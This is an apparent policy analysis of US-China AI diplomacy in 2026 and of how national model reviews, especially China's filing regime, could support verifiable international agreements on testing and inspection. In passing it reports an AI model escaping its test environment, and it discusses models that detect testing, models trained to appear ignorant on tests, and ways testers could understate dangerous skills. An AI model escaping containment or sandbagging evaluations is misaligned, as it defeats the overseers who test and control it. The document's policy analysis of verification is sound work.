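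Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, was friendlier, telling Newsweek that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He cited China's open-weight models as his main evidence that the country could be trusted. He said that in July, when an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, a Chinese open-weight model helped to stop the attack that followed.

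That is an argument for letting anyone examine a published model, and it suggests that special inspection rights are unnecessary, but it doesn't apply to closed or unreleased models. Less than three weeks after the interview appeared, the commerce ministry proposed its export controls on the largest models, with automatic licences for open-source releases. The proposal is compatible with the position in the interview, but it would make openness depend partly on the ministry's procedures.

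In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, the American sceptics Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) accept that Chinese diplomacy has gained ground in developing countries, but warn that Chinese standards would carry the Communist Party's political preferences. They point to rules on training data and permitted content, and to the registration and review steps developers must complete. In their view, China has so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. But they still want Washington to take part in multilateral rule-making, because otherwise Beijing would write the rules.

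Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objects to any international control. After the September summit, he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. His position conflicts with the UN-centred system in the World Internet Conference report. A bilateral testing arrangement might satisfy Kratsios, but China's official texts lay the groundwork for a much broader one.

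There is also doubt about whether Chinese companies keep their promises. In December 2024, 17 of them signed safety commitments that closely resembled those made by developers from several countries at a summit in Seoul that May. Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. Compliance was patchy elsewhere too, so this record is a better argument for having outsiders check every company's promises than for refusing to deal with China.

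### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, their delegations discussed "guardrails" for the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that they would set up a protocol on best practices for preventing malicious groups from getting such models. Because the protocol was aimed at these groups, neither government had to question the other's developers. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that Beijing wanted to talk because America led in AI.

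In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. President Xi then visited the White House. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while President Trump resisted curbs.

The visit produced the year's only AI commitments that both governments have described in similar terms. The White House fact sheet, which Stan quotes, announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry described the same two items, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said both leaders had decided to call the technology "super intelligence", but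 the Chinese version uses "AI" in the dialogue's name, the "China-US AI Dialogue".

The fact sheet does not define an incident. The practical arrangements also seem to have been incomplete, since *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported as late as 3 October that Washington was going to propose such a system.

That month at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, three American specialists discussed what the next session might achieve. Sheehan recommended technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI, how to test models that can detect when they are being tested, and how to build test environments that models cannot escape. TC260's Framework 3.0 had raised the same problems in September, so they would be a good place for testers to start. Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents,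 some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards and guidelines.

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that by late October the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit, in Shenzhen. In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

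The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the security risks of AI and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

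The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, attributes this account to Bessent alone. Xi's published sentence about human control does not mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

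| Date in 2026 | Form | Content | Testing of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Statement by Bessent | Protocol on keeping powerful models from malicious groups | Not mentioned |
| Late September | Written announcements by both governments | Dialogue on risks and benefits; incident channel | Not in the reported terms |
| 10 November | Prepared remarks by Bessent | Exchange of best practices | Expected |
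| 19 November | Chinese state media's account | Closer coordination on AI risks; human control | Not mentioned |
| 20 November | Interview with Bessent | Humans involved in major military decisions | Not mentioned |

Testing was therefore on the American agenda nine days before the Shenzhen summit, but neither Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview shows that anyone discussed it there. Officials may have discussed testing in private or in a separate session of the dialogue. Reuters expected the presidents to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

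Even if the two sides exchanged best practices, it would be a modest step, because each would describe how it tests its own models and go on testing them alone. The 2022 audit agreement specified which files the inspectors could see and whom they could question. The AI talks have produced nothing comparable. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

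### The filing regime's absence from the talks

Bessent's phrase about testing advanced models before release fairly describes what Chinese officials routinely do. Beijing could have presented that experience as a reason to trust China, or as expertise it could teach.

No one cited China's filing regime as a precedent in the statements described here. Xi, the foreign ministry and Ambassador Xie spoke of human control, guardrails and openness, but neither they nor Bessent mentioned the filings. Dong argues for evaluation before release but doesn't mention that China already requires it for most public chatbots. Wong and Fedasiuk mention registration and review, but as evidence that Chinese AI governance serves the Party.

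The reasons can only be guessed at. The filing tests deal mostly with forbidden speech, so a Chinese negotiator who cited them would invite questions about censorship and get little credit for addressing weapons or hacking. An American negotiator would have little reason to praise a licensing system while Trump was resisting new guardrails at home. The choice of negotiators may also matter. The AI talks developed alongside trade consultations, and Bessent runs the US Treasury, so the CAC may not have had a large part in them.

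If the two sides compare their testing methods, China will have to decide which agency explains its own. CnAISDA has the foreign contacts but no tests of its own. The CAC has tested the most models, though mainly for risks that do not concern Washington. CAICT may be the best choice, because it has measured how readily Chinese models write attack code and has published results that an American tester could compare with CAISI's.

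## How an international agreement could use national reviews

An agreement that went beyond the exchange of best practices Bessent expected would give each side evidence about the other's models, and China's filing system could supply some of it. Four designs, from the least intrusive to the most, would use different parts of that system:

| Design | List of filed services | Company documents | Test accounts | Power to delay a release |
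|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of filing summaries | Yes | In summary | No | No |
| Mutual recognition of national tests | Yes | Test results only | Yes, for Chinese officials | Yes |
| Joint tests in China with foreign observers | Yes, to choose models | Yes, for the models tested | Yes, for both sides | Yes |
| Standing foreign inspectors in companies | As a starting point | Yes, with internal records | Too limited | Only if extended to internal use |

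Governments could check compliance with the less intrusive designs soonest. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements by whether the parties could verify them today or after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate some chance of misuse, but could verify rules about what data centres compute only after the five years.

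The Oxford-led team reached these verdicts by analysis rather than trials. It made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres. These assumptions make the hopeful verdict on data centres more believable, although someone still has to build and install the monitoring hardware.

### Exchanging filing summaries

The CAC could send a foreign counterpart a short record of each filing, with the developer's name, the date, the risks the company tested for and the scores. Companies already submit this information, so sharing it would take little extra work. But the present records would be inadequate for assessing catastrophic risks, because the required tests leave out weapons and hacking and the lists cover services rather than models. The two sides would have to add at least the name of the underlying model, the computing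 power used to develop it and the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model had not been tested for these, recording that would still be useful.

A state could cheat by inflating its scores or leaving out a model. For open-weight models, the recipient can catch false scores by running its own tests. If a summary put a model's refusal rate at 95 per cent and CAISI measured 40 per cent on the same questions, Chinese officials would have to explain the difference. Omissions are harder to catch, because testing the listed models doesn't reveal a missing one. China might not have to lie to leave out a model, because Article 2 exempts internal use.

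### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, each government would test its own companies' models by agreed methods and accept the other's results. The CAC could reuse its test accounts and, more importantly, withhold a filing number until a model had undergone the agreed test. The two sides would need to write a shared set of questions, agree on how to mark the answers, and require developers to supply a version of each model that does not refuse requests.

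They would also have to keep the questions secret, since a developer that obtained them could train its model to appear ignorant. Harack and colleagues include "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. For example, both governments could examine the testing software, while each wrote half the questions and sealed them until the day of the test.

Open-weight models offer a way to check that the two offices test alike. Suppose the CAC and CAISI each drew 500 questions at random from a large shared bank and put them to GLM-5.2, whose true score was 40 per cent. Each measured score would have a standard error of

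√(0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points,

and the difference between them a standard error of about 3.1 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than six points only about one time in twenty, so a larger gap would suggest that one office was doing something differently.

A state that meant to cheat would test GLM-5.2 honestly and falsify the results for a closed model. It might not need to falsify anything, because testers can get a low score for dangerous skills by giving the model poor tools, asking each question once or stopping early. To observers abroad, this would look just like inexperience.

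### Testing together in China

Foreign observers could watch a review in China after the company has opened its test accounts and while it is waiting for permission to launch. They could read the self-assessment, add questions and see the raw answers. The agreement would have to give the observers legal protection, provide a secure site where they could test the weights without removing them, and specify who chooses the models. Keeping the weights in China would avoid most of the export-licensing problem. American audit inspectors already work in China in cooperation with a Chinese regulator.

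The choice of models affects the odds of catching a cheat. Suppose the agreement covers 20 models a year, the CAC reports all 20 results, and observers then repeat the tests on five models picked at random. If officials had falsified four results, the chance that the observers would pick at least one of them is

1 − C(16, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 4,368 / 15,504 ≈ 72 per cent.

If officials had falsified only one, the chance would be 25 per cent. A state may well have only one model it wants to hide, so the observers should concentrate on the most capable models. Officials could still present a tamer copy of the model, so the observers would need to compare its fingerprint with that of the version the company later runs.

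The observers could come from the other government or from an international body. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished three arrangements: states inspect each other, the treaty creates its own inspection body, or it delegates the work to an existing organisation. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties among many countries used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral treaties did.

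That pattern suggests that American and Chinese officials would inspect each other under a bilateral deal. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its figures show what negotiators chose, not what worked. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that states find a neutral secretariat's findings harder to dismiss as political. Given how Chinese commentators reacted to the American scrutiny of Kimi K3, Beijing might well prefer a neutral secretariat.

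### Standing inspectors inside companies

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose the most intrusive design, which they call whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could question employees, examine hardware, and use AI to search the logs for violations. Choussat and Khoja intend the inspections to police a slowdown, including limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, but the same inspectors could check whether a company had tested a model.

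The filing regime would contribute little beyond a list of developers and some staff who are used to dealing with officials. The two governments would have to add a right of entry, protection from secrecy and espionage laws, and a rule for deciding which companies to include.

Choussat and Khoja argue that this could work without new technology, because companies already record most of what an inspector would want to see. Their only other evidence is the history of arms control. For thirteen years from 1988, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while their counterparts did the same in Utah. The case shows that rivals can tolerate permanent inspectors, but the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles and did not need to read the designers' correspondence.

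One objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspection would add little risk because states can already steal these secrets by hacking or recruiting employees. This seems to dismiss the objection too quickly. The US government was angry about the alleged copying of Claude's abilities through the model's outputs, so it would be unlikely to treat the code itself as already lost.

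Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could search for secret AI projects by comparing the makers' sales records with the chips that data centres declare, then looking for gaps using satellite images and electricity data. They would need Chinese chipmakers' records too. But sales records do not always show where a chip ends up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

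Staffing would also be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have to make harder judgements. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so finding the chips does not show whether anyone has broken the rules.

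### A biological-risk rule, step by step

Suppose China and the United States agree that no company may release a model before it passes a test of biological risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) uses a similar rule as an example. In the test, two groups of novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the skills used to make a pathogen. One group has a search engine, and the other also has the model with its refusals removed. The model fails if it raises the success rate by more than an agreed amount.

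Under mutual recognition, the evidence would pass from the Chinese developer to the CAC and then to Washington. American officials would have to trust someone at each step:

1. The developer declares a model that it wants to release. Washington has to trust that it declares every such model.
2. Testers working for the CAC take the weights, record their fingerprint and train away the refusals. Washington has to trust that they started with the right weights and did not damage the model's knowledge of biology.
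3. Specialists run the trial. Washington has to trust their competence and effort.
4. The CAC compares the result with the agreed limit and issues or withholds a filing number. Washington has to trust it to hold back a model from a favoured company.
5. The CAC sends the fingerprint, the result and a record of the trial abroad. Washington has to trust that these are the figures the testers obtained.
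6. The company releases the model. Washington has to trust that it is the same model and that the company will submit later versions for testing.

The second step is awkward because training away the refusals changes the weights, so the tested version and the released version have different fingerprints. If the developer supplied the altered version, nobody could tell from the fingerprints whether it came from the model that the public will use. The testers should therefore make the altered version themselves, so the CAC would need access to the weights, which its filing procedure does not now require.

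The third step would be the easiest for dishonest testers to exploit, because a small trial can miss a large danger. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 30 per cent succeed with it. The usual statistical test would detect that difference about seven times in ten with 50 people in each group, but only about three times in ten with 15. When the test missed it, officials could truthfully report "no significant effect". The agreement would have to set the size of the trial and require positive evidence that the effect is small.

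Foreign observers could watch the second, third and fourth steps and take their own copy of the results, which would remove much of the need for trust. But they would see details that might help someone make a weapon, so both countries would probably insist on observers with security clearance.

For an open-weight model, Washington could check the last step by downloading the weights, computing their fingerprint and repeating the trial. If the model failed, it would be too late to recall it, but China would lose its credibility for the next model. For a closed model, Washington would need cryptographic proof or a visit to the company's servers. These checks would not help with the first step if the developer never declared the model.

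### What a check at release misses

A company could obey the biological-risk rule and still use an untested model internally for a year. During that time an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it, it could escape from its test environment, or the company could have it build a more capable successor. These risks begin during training and testing, before the company has any reason to approach the CAC.

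Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, which show how much of the problem lies outside a release check. States have to confirm that:

- declared models came from the data, code and computation that the developer reported;
- the test results for those models are right;
- known data centres are not doing undeclared work;
- nobody has a hidden data centre.

The Chinese filing tests cover part of the second task, for models going on sale. A ban on internal use before testing would depend on the third and fourth tasks.

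The paper proposes six layers of evidence for these tasks. Three rely on hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. For example, if declared jobs explained only seven of the ten megawatts a data centre was drawing, inspectors could ask what was using the other three. The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, all of which rely on people.

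Drawing on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, Baker and colleagues conclude that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so using several would give states a margin for error. They also write that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and that states could probably evade the hardware layers until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who spoke to a foreign inspector could face prosecution unless the agreement changed the secrecy rules.

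The paper also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Someone could further train an open-weight model on biological data with far fewer chips, and the sensors would probably not detect it.

### When the regulator is the party to be checked

If a Chinese developer cheats without official help, the CAC is the foreign party's best ally, because it can use its inspection powers under Article 19 and stop the launch. But if the Chinese state wants to conceal a model, it can use the same powers to do so. Officials would know which models the foreign party had asked about, could tell the company what to prepare, and could issue a genuine filing number based on a false test. The CAC may also know little about a military project, so its officials could report in good faith that no such model exists.

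An agreement that has to work in this case needs evidence that does not pass through the CAC, such as downloaded weights, satellite images and intercepted communications. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found useful precedents for protecting the last two. In their data, all ten treaty clauses that forbade interference with such surveillance were bilateral, as were all seven bans on concealment. The United States and China could similarly promise not to disguise data centres. On-site interviews would be much more useful if no Chinese official were present.

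Inspections also depend on someone being willing to act on a suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have tended not to request special inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. They propose automatic triggers, so that an unexplained rise in a data centre's computing activity would set off an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. China or the United States could still refuse entry, but the refusal would be on record.

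The United States has the same problem. Under President Trump's June 2026 order on AI oversight, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the classified standard for dangerous hacking skills and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this combination of roles and recommends that federally funded research centres assess the standards instead. Chinese officials would have even more reason to object, since they would be relying on the word of an American spy agency.

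### What the United States could offer in return

To offer China equal treatment, Washington would need an office that can test American models, share the results and delay a release. CAISI is the obvious candidate but a weak one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It can test only models whose weights it can download or that companies choose to show it.

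The federal government as a whole has more influence than CAISI's position suggests. The June order asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. Participation is officially voluntary. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited a new model that month to customers the administration had approved, and that Anthropic took two models offline after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Given that ban, the government is unlikely to accept Chinese testers soon.

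American officials also keep their method secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the testing framework in August but had not published it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system and asked whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until Beijing knows the answer, it cannot tell whether joint tests of American models are possible. It also cannot agree to recognise tests whose methods it has never seen.

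Three bills before Congress in late 2026 would put American review on a firmer footing. Hashim and colleagues compared them and found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would suit different kinds of agreement:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is the closest match to China's filing system and would make mutual recognition easiest. Independent organisations, rather than officials, would do the testing.
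- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as public use. They could receive foreign colleagues, and their powers would cover the models that Article 2 exempts in China.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would also rely on independent organisations. American officials could share those organisations' findings but would have no common pass mark to offer.

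The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want compulsory incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Congress has passed none of the bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, routine testing would not begin until the second half of 2028.

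Money and staff would matter as much as legal powers. Commenting on an earlier proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a release requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggested that, with roughly five leading developers to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

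Private auditors will come first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. The companies could let the US government share the findings with the Chinese government in a first exchange of summaries, but American officials could not yet promise that every American developer had taken part.
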